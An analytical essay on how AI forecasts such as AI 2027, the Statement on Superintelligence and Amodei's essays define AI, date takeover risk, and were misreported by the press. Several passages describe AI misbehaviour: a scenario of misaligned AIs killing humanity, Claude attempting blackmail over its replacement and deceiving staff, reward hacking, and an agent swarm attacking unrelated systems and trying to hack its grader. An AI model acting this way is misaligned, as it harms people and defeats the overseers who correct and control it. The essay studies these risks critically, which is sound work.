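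This makes little difference for most of the series. Kokotajlo's answer about remote jobs was 2027, the same as his medians for AGI shortly before and after. His answer about the intelligence explosion was 2028, the year he had given for AGI two months earlier. Automating remote jobs is also close to the model's test for TED-AI.

The point of no return is a different kind of milestone because it concerns the danger itself. It suggests a moment after which people can no longer prevent a bad outcome, which could come before or after AI matches top experts. This milestone also appears at one of the two largest jumps in the graph, where the forecast moves from 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 that November. Part of that change may reflect a shift in Kokotajlo's views and part a change in the question, but the graph doesn't show how much each contributed. His median in August 2021 was 2029, so he probably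 came to expect AGI much sooner around that time. But a reader who sees only the graph would not know that one of its points is a forecast of when it will be too late to prevent a bad outcome.

### From superintelligence to takeover

The numerical forecasts stop at superintelligence, and the story covers the rest. Its AIs develop goals that differ from people's, and because they now design their own successors, they pass those goals on. Lifland said that the forecasters considered this kind of failure the most likely outcome, but that any specific set of goals was a guess. He remembered giving the set in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

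In the AI 2027 scenario, the AIs become superintelligent in 2027. They are "not in a rush", as Lifland put it, and do not kill people until 2030, once robots and factories allow them to survive without human help.

*AI 2027* explicitly connects its automation forecast to its takeover warning. The forecasters date the automation of coding, estimate how long superintelligence would take to follow, and describe how it might acquire harmful aims and use its abilities. They don't claim that an Automated Coder, which could replace a company's programmers and might arrive by 2028, could defeat humanity, and such a claim would be hard to defend. A warning only about superintelligence with its own aims would still make sense, but its date would depend on the estimated time between the automation of coding and superintelligence. In December 2025, Lifland estimated a 40% chance that this would be at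 least three years.

A slow takeoff would not necessarily give people much longer to act. In the AI 2027 scenario, the crucial vote takes place in 2027, about three years before the killing, and people lose their best chance of keeping control when they let AIs they do not trust design the next generation. If a takeover would happen this way, the date when AI automates research matters more for prevention than the date of the takeover. But this assumes the AIs already have harmful aims by then, and the forecasters have no trend to extrapolate for such aims.

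## Press coverage of AI forecasts

When the AI Futures Project released its new forecasting model in December 2025, several news organisations reported it as news about the end of humanity. The Guardian's report of 6 January 2026 had the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The expert was Kokotajlo, and the dates he and his colleagues had delayed were for AI that can automate coding and for the superintelligence they expect to follow.

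The Irish Examiner reprinted the Guardian article under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, but the text is more accurate than the headline. The opening sentence mentions Kokotajlo's "timeline for AI doom", then explains that he now thinks AI will take longer to code autonomously, and therefore longer to speed up its own progress towards superintelligence. The next sentence describes *AI 2027* as a scenario in which a superintelligence outwits world leaders and destroys humanity.

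Anyone who reads both sentences can follow the article's brief argument from coding to superintelligence to extinction, and can disagree with any part of it. Someone who sees only the headline learns that an expert has a date for humanity's possible destruction and has moved it back. But the new model has no such date. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) points out that the forecasters' update leaves open whether and when AI will destroy humanity. The word "possible" in the Guardian's headline indicates that the destruction may never happen, but readers can't tell from the headline that the date moved back was for something else.

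### The same forecast under other headlines

The worst mistake was in the business magazine Inc, where *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (Sheridan, 2026) said that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027, according to a blog's copy of the article. Kokotajlo did not predict this. In the scenario he co-wrote, *AI 2027*, AI becomes superintelligent in December 2027 and kills almost everyone in 2030. Sheridan then wrote that Kokotajlo now expects superintelligence in 2034 and does not know if or when AI will destroy humanity. Because the article compares an old date for extinction with a new date for superintelligence, it makes Kokotajlo appear to have withdrawn a prediction of extinction that he never made.

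The Daily Mirror ran the headline "AI expert reveals exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity". "Exactly" is wrong even for the milestones the forecasters did date, since their ranges covered decades.

The Independent's headline, "AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns in 'doom timeline'", makes it look as though the expert had helped to set the forecast's date. Fazl Barez, the Oxford AI safety researcher it quotes, had nothing to do with the forecast and told the newspaper that he disagreed with its timeline. His remark about the last technology was conditional on people failing to make AI safe, and he called the timing and likelihood of that outcome an open question. He was more worried that people would gradually lose the ability to think and act for themselves as they rely more on AI, which could happen without any AI outplanning humanity.

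The Independent's article is more careful. It describes extinction as only one of the scenario's outcomes and notes that the new model does not include a date for AI dominating humanity. But it reports a delay of about three years, even though the dates it gives for superintelligence, 2027 and 2034, are seven years apart. It also presents a post Kokotajlo wrote in November as his explanation of the December update.

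Earlier coverage had treated the year in the scenario's title as a date for catastrophe. The Week's *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?* quotes a description of the forecast that says superintelligence could emerge by 2027. It also reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in a test after reading fictitious emails about its replacement. The test result is some evidence that AI might act against people, which a forecast of coding cannot provide, but it does not show that AI could win a conflict with humanity in 2027 or any other year.

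TechCentral.ie described the change more accurately, writing that the update had pushed the expected arrival of superintelligence back to 2034. But it wrongly dated the extinction in the story to the mid-2030s.

### Modes, medians and the forecasters' corrections

The AI Futures Project responded with a list of errors in the coverage. The first was that the Guardian, Inc and the Mirror had implied that the forecasters were confident a milestone such as AGI or superintelligence would arrive in 2027. The forecasters had only thought 2027 was the most likely single year (the mode). Their medians, the dates by which they thought the milestone had a 50% chance of arriving, were later.

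The mode and median of a forecast can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and leaves the other 45% for later years or never. The mode is 2027, the most likely single year, although the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI will not arrive then. The median is 2030, because the cumulative chance is 45% by the end of 2029 and 55% by the end of 2030. If the forecaster mentioned the mode one year and the median the next, a journalist could report a three-year delay even though the forecast had not changed.

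The second correction concerned this kind of comparison. The Guardian, the Independent, the Mirror and the Washington Post had compared the old mode with the date the new model gives when every setting is at its median value. Neither figure was a median, and the second can be quite different from the median of all the model's simulations.

Suppose AGI needs two pieces of research, done in parallel, and each is equally likely to take one, two or six years. The median time for each piece is two years, but in five of the nine equally likely combinations at least one piece takes six years, so the median wait for AGI is six years.

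The third correction was that the same four newspapers had reported a forecast on the project's website as Kokotajlo's view. The forecast was based on the settings of Lifland, who generally expects later dates than Kokotajlo.

These errors made the change look larger than it was. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by between two and three years, but a reader who compared 2027 with 2034 would think he had moved his forecast by seven.

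The forecasters were partly to blame. They admitted that they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently, and they changed the website to display Kokotajlo's settings by default. But a careful reporter could have avoided some of the mistakes. The forecasters had added a note to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) on 22 November 2025, about six weeks before the Guardian's report, explaining that 2027 was their most likely year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". The website had also stated whose settings it used. The forecasters wrote to each publication's contact address, but only one replied, and it denied that anything was wrong.

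None of the three corrections addresses the step from a coding milestone to extinction. The forecasters list all four headlines about humanity's end or "doom", but they object only to the treatment of dates and probabilities. Even for Inc, they object to the implied confidence that a milestone would arrive in 2027, not to the claim that humanity would end that year. They say in a note that takeoff is at least as important to forecast as the arrival of AGI and gets far less attention, but this still leaves out what a superintelligence would do next. Perhaps they thought the link to extinction was reasonable, since their own story contains it.

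### Does the scenario invite the headline?

An editor could defend the Guardian's headline by pointing out that the forecasters themselves had given a date for extinction. They presented *AI 2027* as their best guess about the future and wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy". When Astral Codex Ten announced the scenario, it suggested that AI with harmful aims could move against people "as early as 2030". Sympathetic interviewers understood it similarly. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, introduced the story as a path to AGI by 2027 and AI takeover by 2030. A delay in AGI would presumably delay the takeover too.

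This is a good reason to mention extinction in the headline, since a reader who learned only that an expert had changed his mind about automated coding would not know why he considered it important. It is a weaker reason to say that the date of extinction has moved. The scenario has two endings and humanity survives in one of them, so the forecasters had not simply predicted extinction. In the ending where everyone dies, the AIs wait until robots and factories can support them, and the new model does not estimate how long that would take. A delay to automated coding suggests that this kind of extinction would also come later, but does not show how much later.

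Some experts quoted in the coverage doubted the step from advanced AI to real-world power, which the headlines skipped. Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, told reporters that a superintelligent computer could not simply be dropped into military or government structures that had evolved over decades. Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, thought that a scenario like *AI 2027* would require AI with far more practical skills, and that institutions and politics would slow everything down. eWeek printed both objections under a line about an AI doomsayer rethinking the timeline for "Humanity's End". The forecasters could reply that a superintelligence would be good at overcoming such obstacles, but that is a claim about power and needs separate evidence.

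The Guardian could have made clear what its eleven-word headline refers to without lengthening it. A headline only about the AI whose date had changed could read "Leading AI expert says AI will take longer to automate coding". One only about the danger could read "AI forecasters' new model gives no date for destruction of humanity", which is accurate but not very newsworthy. With one more word, the headline could include both the delay and the danger: "Superintelligence that could destroy humanity is further off, says leading AI expert". This version links both the date and the danger to superintelligence, and "could" leaves room for doubt about whether it would be hostile.

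The defence does not help Inc or the Mirror. Nothing in the scenario supports an extinction in April 2027 or an exact countdown.

### When the dates moved closer

Three months after the press reported a delay, the forecasters reversed much of it. The AI Futures Project began its April 2026 update with "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" General web searches turn up no report of this update by the Guardian, the Independent, Inc or the Mirror, though one of them may have covered it. Anyone who had seen only the January headlines could easily have kept believing that the forecasters were becoming less worried.

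The forecasters moved their dates again in November, after the August forecasts described earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI able to do all of a company's AI research would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI.

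Lifland and colleagues also explained why the date mattered for safety. They argued that companies were not on track to give such an AI the aims they intended, and that using one with the wrong aims to build its successors would put people in "an extremely bad position". This link between automated research and loss of control depends on the claim about aims, which METR's measurements of progress do not test.

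At least some of the November coverage put the right milestone in the headline. In China, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reported the update under a headline that translates roughly as "Former OpenAI researcher changes his mind: a super AI researcher may come next year". The article also warned that METR's figure of about 80% for AI's share of the speed-up was a guess. A week later, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), a report for the military news site Defense One, ran under a headline about experts who thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Its summary line gave the connecting premise that AI is speeding up research and might create "a runaway loop".

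### Two pieces that define AGI

Two *New York Times* journalists defined AGI differently in March 2025. In *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready*, Roose (2025) described it as a general-purpose AI that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Ezra Klein set a higher standard in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, his interview with Ben Buchanan, former top AI adviser in the Biden White House. Klein introduced AGI as AI that can "beat humans at almost any cognitive task". An AI that met Klein's definition would probably be better than most people at planning, persuasion and hacking, so it would have more of the abilities needed for a takeover than one that met only Roose's. Neither definition requires the AI to have aims of its own.

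Roose predicted that one or more companies would *claim* to have built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. The date of such a claim may differ from the date AGI is built, since a company might make the claim too early to attract investors, or delay it to avoid attention from regulators. Roose expected people to argue about whether the system was "real" AGI and thought these arguments mostly wouldn't matter. That view is reasonable if the worry is that society is unprepared for AI that can do most office work, because such AI would disrupt employment whatever people called it. But it would be a poor basis for a warning of takeover, which depends on exactly which abilities and aims the system has.

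Klein attributed his date for AGI, "just a couple of years", to people in AI laboratories, researchers who follow their work and former officials. During the interview, he described policy discussions as starting from the idea that perhaps the most transformative technology in history would arrive within two to three years. His definition therefore covers AGI's impact on society as well as its existence and abilities. Yet AI could beat people at almost any cognitive task in 2027 and still take many years to transform the economy, just as factories were slow to benefit from electricity.

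This stretch is less serious than the one in the Guardian's headline, because Klein and Buchanan were discussing national security and economic strength, which AI of the kind Klein defined could clearly affect. Buchanan said the Biden administration had been laying a foundation for something it did not expect to arrive during its term. That preparation makes sense even if AI never tries to take control.

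Journalists can also report on the danger without using automation forecasts to say when it will arrive. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what AI would have to get much better at before humanity could lose control: planning by itself over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. Automated coding might help with several of these, but forecasts of the abilities themselves would be much better evidence of how soon a takeover could happen.

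## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, the 30-word Statement on Superintelligence, and this time defined the AI it was worried about. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed it, as did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump. It soon had more than 50,000 signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

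The definition comes in an introductory paragraph, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The drafters praise AI tools, then report that many leading AI companies openly aim to build superintelligence "in the coming decade", which they describe as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks." They write that this has raised concerns ranging from "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" to lost freedoms, national security risks "and even potential human extinction."

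### One kind of AI, several kinds of harm

AI that met this definition could plausibly cause every harm on the list, but much weaker AI could cause most of them. If an AI were only as good as an average accountant but cost a tenth as much, employers might stop hiring accountants. A government could threaten civil liberties by using existing AI to monitor private messages. Extinction comes closest to requiring superintelligence, although huge numbers of human-level AIs, or terrorists with a good scientific assistant, might also be able to cause it.

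The Statement on Superintelligence covers only one kind of AI, unlike the 2023 letter, but its proposed prohibition would still allow many of the harms it lists. A company could automate most office work with AI just short of superintelligence and comply fully. The listed concerns are arguably about the race to superintelligence, which would produce weaker AI along the way, but the prohibition covers only superintelligence itself. It would therefore give little protection to someone who signed mainly out of fear for jobs.

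### What a company's goal is evidence of

In the statement, "the coming decade" is when companies say they want to build superintelligence. That is a goal, whereas a forecast would give the likelihood that they succeed. A company that gave itself only a 20% chance might still try if the reward were large enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, does forecast "a serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans in the same period. Readers can ask how large that chance is and what supports the estimate, but those questions don't apply to a goal.

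Ambitious ten-year goals have a mixed record. President Kennedy said in 1961 that the United States should land a man on the moon before the decade was out, and NASA did it in 1969. In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason and converse, but it fell well short. Both projects had money and official backing, but NASA's engineers had a much better idea of how to reach their goal.

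AI researchers disagree about whether companies know how to reach superintelligence. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* (Nolan, 2025) lists Meta among the companies pursuing it. But The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that today's large language models were heading for a technological dead end. A company's pursuit of superintelligence is therefore not good evidence that even its own senior scientists expect its methods to work.

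Stated goals also help companies sell products. In *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, O'Brien (2025) points out that the companies pursuing superintelligence sometimes exaggerate what their products can do. An OpenAI researcher had recently announced that ChatGPT had solved open problems in mathematics, when it had found solutions that were already online. Tegmark replied that plenty of AI was overhyped, but that progress over the previous four years had still been faster than most people predicted. That record is better evidence of when superintelligence might arrive than any company's stated goal.

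A stated goal is still good evidence that somebody will try to build superintelligence. Trying makes success more likely, and the stated goal answers the objection that no one would be reckless enough to try. It is also most of the evidence needed to justify a prohibition. If a company announces that it wants to dam a river, the government can require a permit without predicting when the dam will be finished.

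### How the date changed in the retelling

The organisers and the press soon presented forecasts alongside the goal, and often changed the definition as well. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), is now dated March 2026, but journalists quoted it on the day of the launch. TIME interviewed Aguirre, the institute's executive director. Altman had talked about superintelligence a month earlier in an interview with the German newspaper Die Welt, which *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes.

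| Source | The AI described | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| The statement's introduction | Significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | The coming decade, as a company goal |
| Press release | Outperforms all humans at *most* cognitive tasks | Under ten years, according to "leading AI experts" |
| Bengio, in the press release | Surpasses *most individuals* across *most* cognitive tasks | Possible within "just a few years" |
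| The organisers, in TIME | Surpasses human performance on all useful tasks | Possible in one to two years |
| Altman, in Die Welt | Makes scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own | "Very plausible" in a couple of years |

Bengio's estimate of a few years is for AI that many experts could still outperform. He then discussed how to advance safely "toward superintelligence", so he evidently considered it a later stage. But the press release quotes him first, and a hurried reader could easily mistake his estimate for a forecast of superintelligence. Nolan quoted him accurately and noted that there was no consensus on when, or whether, superintelligence would arrive.

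The organisers' estimate of one to two years was the earliest they thought superintelligence could arrive, so it gives little indication of when they thought it likely. A month after the launch, TIME's *THE AI BAN WE NEED* (2025) reported that "many experts" expected it within five years at the current pace.

The news agency AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported that Altman had said in September that superintelligence could be achieved within five years. AFP seems to have meant his Die Welt interview, since the newspaper's owner, Axel Springer, had organised the event where he spoke. In the interview, Altman said he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there were no models that "do things that we ourselves cannot do". He thought AI would start to feel like something people could properly call superintelligence once it could make discoveries that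 unaided humans could not. He could also imagine AI doing 30% to 40% of the economy's tasks in the not very distant future.

An AI could meet Altman's standard in chemistry and be hopeless at diplomacy. AFP's report therefore combines a date for one kind of AI with a warning about another, and readers would have had trouble noticing because both are called "superintelligence". Under Altman's definition, the statement would be a call to ban AI that makes new scientific discoveries, which is close to what its drafters hope to get from AI tools. Altman's remarks also don't support a five-year forecast for superintelligence as the statement defines it.

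Immediately after quoting Altman and Tegmark, AFP quoted Aguirre's complaint that companies were racing towards "smarter-than-human AI that is designed to replace people". As in the 2023 letter, "replace" can apply to workers or to the species. Aguirre's remark makes most sense as one about work, because companies design AI to do people's jobs, while the leading laboratories do not say they are designing it to succeed humanity. Prince Harry's comment that AI should "serve humanity, not replace it" suggests something much larger than job losses. A reader who sees a five-year prediction followed by a remark about replacing people could conclude that humanity has five years left, which neither Altman nor Aguirre said.

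Other outlets loosened the definition. O'Brien wrote of AI designed to surpass humans "at many tasks", a standard that AI had already met, under a Fortune headline about banning superintelligence "before it destroys the world". SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) replaced superintelligence with AGI, which it defined much as O'Brien had defined superintelligence. Mary-Anne Williams, an AI researcher at UNSW Sydney who signed the statement, kept closer to the original in Asia Times, where she called superintelligence "a concrete engineering goal for the coming decade."

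### Superhuman skill and independent aims

Superintelligence as the statement defines it would have most of the abilities of a superhuman strategic actor. Jeffrey Ladish, another signatory whom thezvi quotes, pointed out that the definition covers far more than maths and coding. An AI that met the definition could out-think people at persuasion, hacking, research and politics.

It is less clear whether "all humans" means each person separately or everyone together. Nolan took it to mean everyone together, writing of AI that could outperform "the entirety of humanity". The difference matters because an AI could be better than any single general or hacker and still lose to thousands of them working together, especially if they controlled its electricity supply. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, supports Nolan's reading. By Aguirre's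 definition, even "full" AGI would have the kind of intelligence that large groups of top experts have when combined, and superintelligence would go beyond that. Such AI could probably overcome organised opposition wherever the outcome depended on thinking.

On either reading, the definition leaves out whether the AI has aims of its own, though some supporters wrote as if it covered this. The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control, but the definition is only about performance. Williams went from skill at tasks to a "superintelligent agent" that is told to end climate change and decides to eliminate the species causing it, because it "understands its instructions too literally". That would be an odd failing in an AI that outperforms everyone at essentially all cognitive tasks, since one of those tasks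 is working out what people mean. The more serious worry is that the AI would understand what people meant and disregard it. Whether that would happen depends on how companies train it and how much they let it do unsupervised.

The companies' goal is limited evidence about takeover. They say they are trying to build AI with superhuman skill, not AI that pursues its own aims and defeats everyone who resists, which they would build only if something had gone badly wrong. Their goal therefore gives a target date only for the abilities and doesn't indicate when an AI might have such aims.

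This gap weakens the statement less than it would weaken a prediction of takeover. The signatories ask that no one build superintelligence until scientists agree it would be controllable, and not knowing what aims it would have is a reason to ask for that. Aguirre made a stronger claim when he told TIME that after superintelligence "the machines are going to be in charge", whether it came soon or took a while. That claim does not depend on when superintelligence arrives, but it does need an argument about aims and power, which he did not give in the interview.

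Dean Ball, a former AI policy adviser in the Trump White House, expects superintelligence fairly soon but rejects the danger. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Ball thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely in under 20 years. *What if superintelligence is just weak*, a reply to one of Ball's essays, argues that he wrongly assumes AI would have to be all-powerful to wipe people out, when being better than us would be enough. That might be true if AI were better than humanity acting together, but Ball's doubts would be more plausible if it were only better than each person individually.

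### Banning something without defining it

Ball also led the objections to the statement itself. In a podcast debate with Tegmark, which Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Ball called the concept of superintelligence "quite nebulous". He argued that a ban would need a legal definition and that many plausible definitions would prohibit AI that people want. He imagined a system that had solved the open problems in mathematics, was speeding up science and AI research, and was better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning. He guessed that such a system would exist by about 2030 without posing the risks that worried Tegmark.

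This is a strong objection to the looser definitions. Ball's system might well count as superintelligent under the press release's "most cognitive tasks", and it would certainly count under O'Brien's "many tasks". It might not count under the statement's own definition, because it could be mediocre at persuasion or military strategy. But a regulator would find it hard to decide how many tasks amount to "essentially all", and Ball's system would do some of the research that could lead it to meet that definition.

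Tegmark replied that a law need not define superintelligence. Companies would have to satisfy independent experts that a powerful system was safe, much as drug companies do, and for very powerful systems this would include showing that the company could control the system. Ball said this was a licensing system rather than a ban, and Tegmark agreed that he was modelling it on the rules for other technologies. His proposal deals with much of the legal difficulty, but only by dropping the word "superintelligence", on which the statement depends. Officials would still have to decide which systems were powerful enough to need the strictest tests.

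In an earlier exchange online, Tegmark had pointed out that people demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour rules are far easier to put into practice. He added that he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply said never to build superintelligence. The safety condition troubled him because he did not see how researchers could meet it without building at least part of a superintelligence. Kokotajlo, who had signed the statement, was surprised, since he assumed the drafters had included the condition to win over people like Ball. Scott Alexander defended such vague statements, arguing that people can first show they share a concern and then work out a policy.

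The signatory thezvi suggested that the statement should in practice be read as prohibiting any step with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. Forecasts matter again under this reading, because someone has to judge whether the next model could be superintelligent. Critics who expect superintelligence to be many years away should also expect the ban to have little effect until then.

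### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026), which the institute supported, begins by warning of a "race to replace" in which AI takes over from people as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, "then in most jobs and decision-making roles". It warns that power would become concentrated in "unaccountable institutions and their machines". The declaration treats the replacement of humanity itself as a separate idea, which it attributes to an influential fringe. This distinction removes the ambiguity in Aguirre's remark of the previous October.

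The order of events is a connecting premise. People could lose control because institutions hand their decisions to AI. This requires widespread deployment, but not an AI that sets out to win a conflict. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) reports that Aguirre similarly warned at the launch that AI companies would eliminate jobs and concentrate power "within a handful of billionaires and their machines". The phrase leaves open whether the billionaires or the machines would end up in charge, and only control by the machines would be an AI takeover.

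The declaration gives no date for any of this. It repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence until the same two conditions are met, but doesn't define superintelligence. A separate principle rules out AI designed so that it can copy itself, improve itself without human involvement, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. These abilities are more relevant to takeover than superhuman skill at tasks is, and a regulator could test for some of them without deciding whether a system was superintelligent.

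## Dario Amodei's essays on powerful AI

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described the AI he expects, which he calls "powerful AI", in much more detail than the Statement on Superintelligence does. He defined the term in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about AI's benefits, and repeated the definition in full in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay about its risks. Readers can therefore check whether his forecasts and warnings are about the same kind of AI.

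### What powerful AI can do

Amodei defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner "across most relevant fields", such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can do anything a person working remotely can do, including using the internet, ordering materials and giving people instructions, and it does all of this better than the most capable humans in the world. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

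In Amodei's definition, powerful AI can be given tasks that take hours, days or weeks and does them independently, as a good employee would, asking for clarification when necessary. Since someone else sets the tasks, nothing in the definition gives the AI aims of its own.

In the rest of the definition, Amodei describes how a company could use the computers that trained the model to run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although slow software or the physical world might limit that speed. The copies could do unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter."

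Such an AI could automate any work done at a computer. It could also automate AI research, which is largely programming, mathematics and engineering. It would have much of the ability of a superhuman strategic actor, but it would be one only if it had aims of its own.

### One country, two dangers

Amodei imagines that a country of 50 million such geniuses appears around 2027, and asks what the national security adviser of a major state should worry about. The country might be hostile and able to dominate the world, or it might trade peacefully but be so productive that it causes mass unemployment or concentrates wealth. The other worries are that terrorists use it, that a dictator or company uses it to seize power, and that rapid change destabilises the world. The same AI could therefore cause job losses or a takeover, depending on its aims.

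The imagined country is slightly more capable than the AI described in the definition, because its inhabitants far surpass any "statesman" and the definition does not list statecraft among its fields. The difference is small, since the clause about remote work would presumably cover negotiating by video call. But it matters for the forecast, because AI might surpass the best biologists years before it surpasses the best diplomats.

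In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that there was "a decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and "a very strong chance" within the next few. These estimates are in tension with his warning earlier in the essay that nothing in it was meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood." In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he had written that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. Both essays are more specific about timing than his 2023 Senate testimony, which gave no date for the risk that AI itself might threaten humanity.

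Amodei's main evidence is that AI gets predictably better at almost every measurable cognitive skill as developers add computing power and training tasks, a trend he and his co-founders were among the first to document. In three years AI had gone from struggling with primary-school arithmetic to making progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and some of the strongest engineers he knew had handed it almost all their coding. If the trend continues, he wrote, AI is certain to surpass people at virtually every task within a few years. That conclusion is too strong even if the trend continues, because the trend covers only skills that researchers can measure. No test of an AI's ability to run a foreign ministry is as reliable as a test suite is for checking whether a program works.

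He also expects AI to speed up its own development. AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, and he thought it might build the next generation of AI by itself within one to two years. His predicted date for powerful AI is therefore partly a forecast of when AI research will be automated.

Amodei writes that the country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, and that the key question is whether it would. He rejects the view that AI trained to follow instructions could never turn on people, because AI systems have already behaved in many unintended ways. He also rejects the view that training will inevitably make AI seek power, because he thinks it wrongly assumes that an AI single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. A critic on LessWrong, in *on the adolescence of technology*, replies that this single-mindedness is a carefully argued conclusion, not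 a hidden assumption.

Amodei himself thinks AI could go wrong in many ways, none of them certain. An AI might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, take a moral idea to an extreme, or develop a personality that would count as paranoid or violent in a person. In one experiment, Anthropic gave its model Claude training data suggesting that the company was evil, and Claude deceived and undermined the company's employees. He also cites tests in which Claude attempted blackmail.

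Critics call such experiments artificial. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar unnoticed traps, and that one of the worrying results came from Anthropic's real training environments. Claude cheated on tasks despite instructions not to, and then began to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had decided it was a "bad person". These results show that training can produce harmful behaviour by accident, but they are much weaker evidence that an AI would pursue a hostile aim for months while hiding it from everyone, which a takeover would probably require.

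Amodei essentially warns that millions of AIs smarter than Nobel laureates may exist by 2027 or 2028, that they would have a fairly good chance of taking over if they tried, and that there is a real but unknown chance that they would try. His date and his warning therefore both concern powerful AI. If the warning concerned only a superhuman strategic actor, his forecast would be incomplete, because he estimates when AI will have the abilities of such an actor but not when it might have the aims.

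### Entry-level office jobs

Amodei's best-known prediction about work concerns AI weaker than the Nobel-level systems his essays describe. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. To replace the trainees who check its contracts, a law firm only needs AI that is about as good as a trainee and much cheaper.

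The jobs prediction also depends on employers adopting AI, while the prediction about powerful AI only requires that it exist. Half of entry-level jobs could therefore disappear before powerful AI exists, or years after. Anyone who cites the jobs prediction as evidence that a takeover could happen by 2030 is using a date for a much less capable system.

Amodei's policy proposals address AI takeover and job losses separately. In June 2026 he called for mandatory tests of whether AI could escape control or automate AI research, and for tests covering cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A separate economic plan included wage insurance and a larger safety net. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* presents that plan as the other side of "the same challenge".

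### Winning by numbers

The powerful AI Amodei describes is smarter than almost everyone alive, but Karnofsky argued in 2022 that AI could defeat humanity without being smarter than the best humans. If he is right, a forecast of AI that can do people's jobs is much more relevant to takeover. His argument depends on the AIs' numbers, speed, coordination, shared aims and access to resources.

The numbers come from the fact that training an AI takes vastly more computation than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training has the hardware to run a great many copies. Karnofsky estimated that whoever created the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. For example, if training took 10^30 calculations and one copy working at human speed needed 10^14 calculations a second, or about 3 × 10^21 a year, the computation used for training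 could run roughly 300 million copies for a year.

This estimate could easily be too high. AI that reasons at length before it answers takes far more computing power to run, and its owner will want some of the chips for training the next model. But even one per cent of the figure would be three million copies, which is more than the entire US armed forces, including reserves. Copies working for customers count too, if they could be turned against people later.

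A million copies of an AI working at ten times human speed do as much thinking as ten million people. But work is often slowed by things other than thinking. Faster coding speeds up AI research only so far because experiments take time, and an AI building drones would similarly have to wait for factories. Speed would help most where the whole contest takes place on computers, as in hacking or spreading propaganda, and there AI might do a great deal of damage before officials had met.

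A company could make it difficult for the copies to coordinate by running each one in a closed environment, recording every message and having another AI read the records. But AI agents are more useful when they work together, so companies have a strong reason to let them communicate.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) describes what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents coordinated in ways nobody had asked for. The agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them, and some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. The incident is good evidence that AI agents can coordinate against their operators' wishes, but the attempt to hack the grader suggests that they were pursuing a good score, an aim that might not outlast the task.

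The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the AIs would share aims. Millions of AIs with different aims would not act as a single force any more than millions of people do, and AIs built by rival companies might keep one another in check. Amodei replies that companies train their AIs in similar ways, so the training could fail in similar ways, and that most AIs may derive from a few underlying models. He adds that even a small hostile minority could win if attacking is easier than defending.

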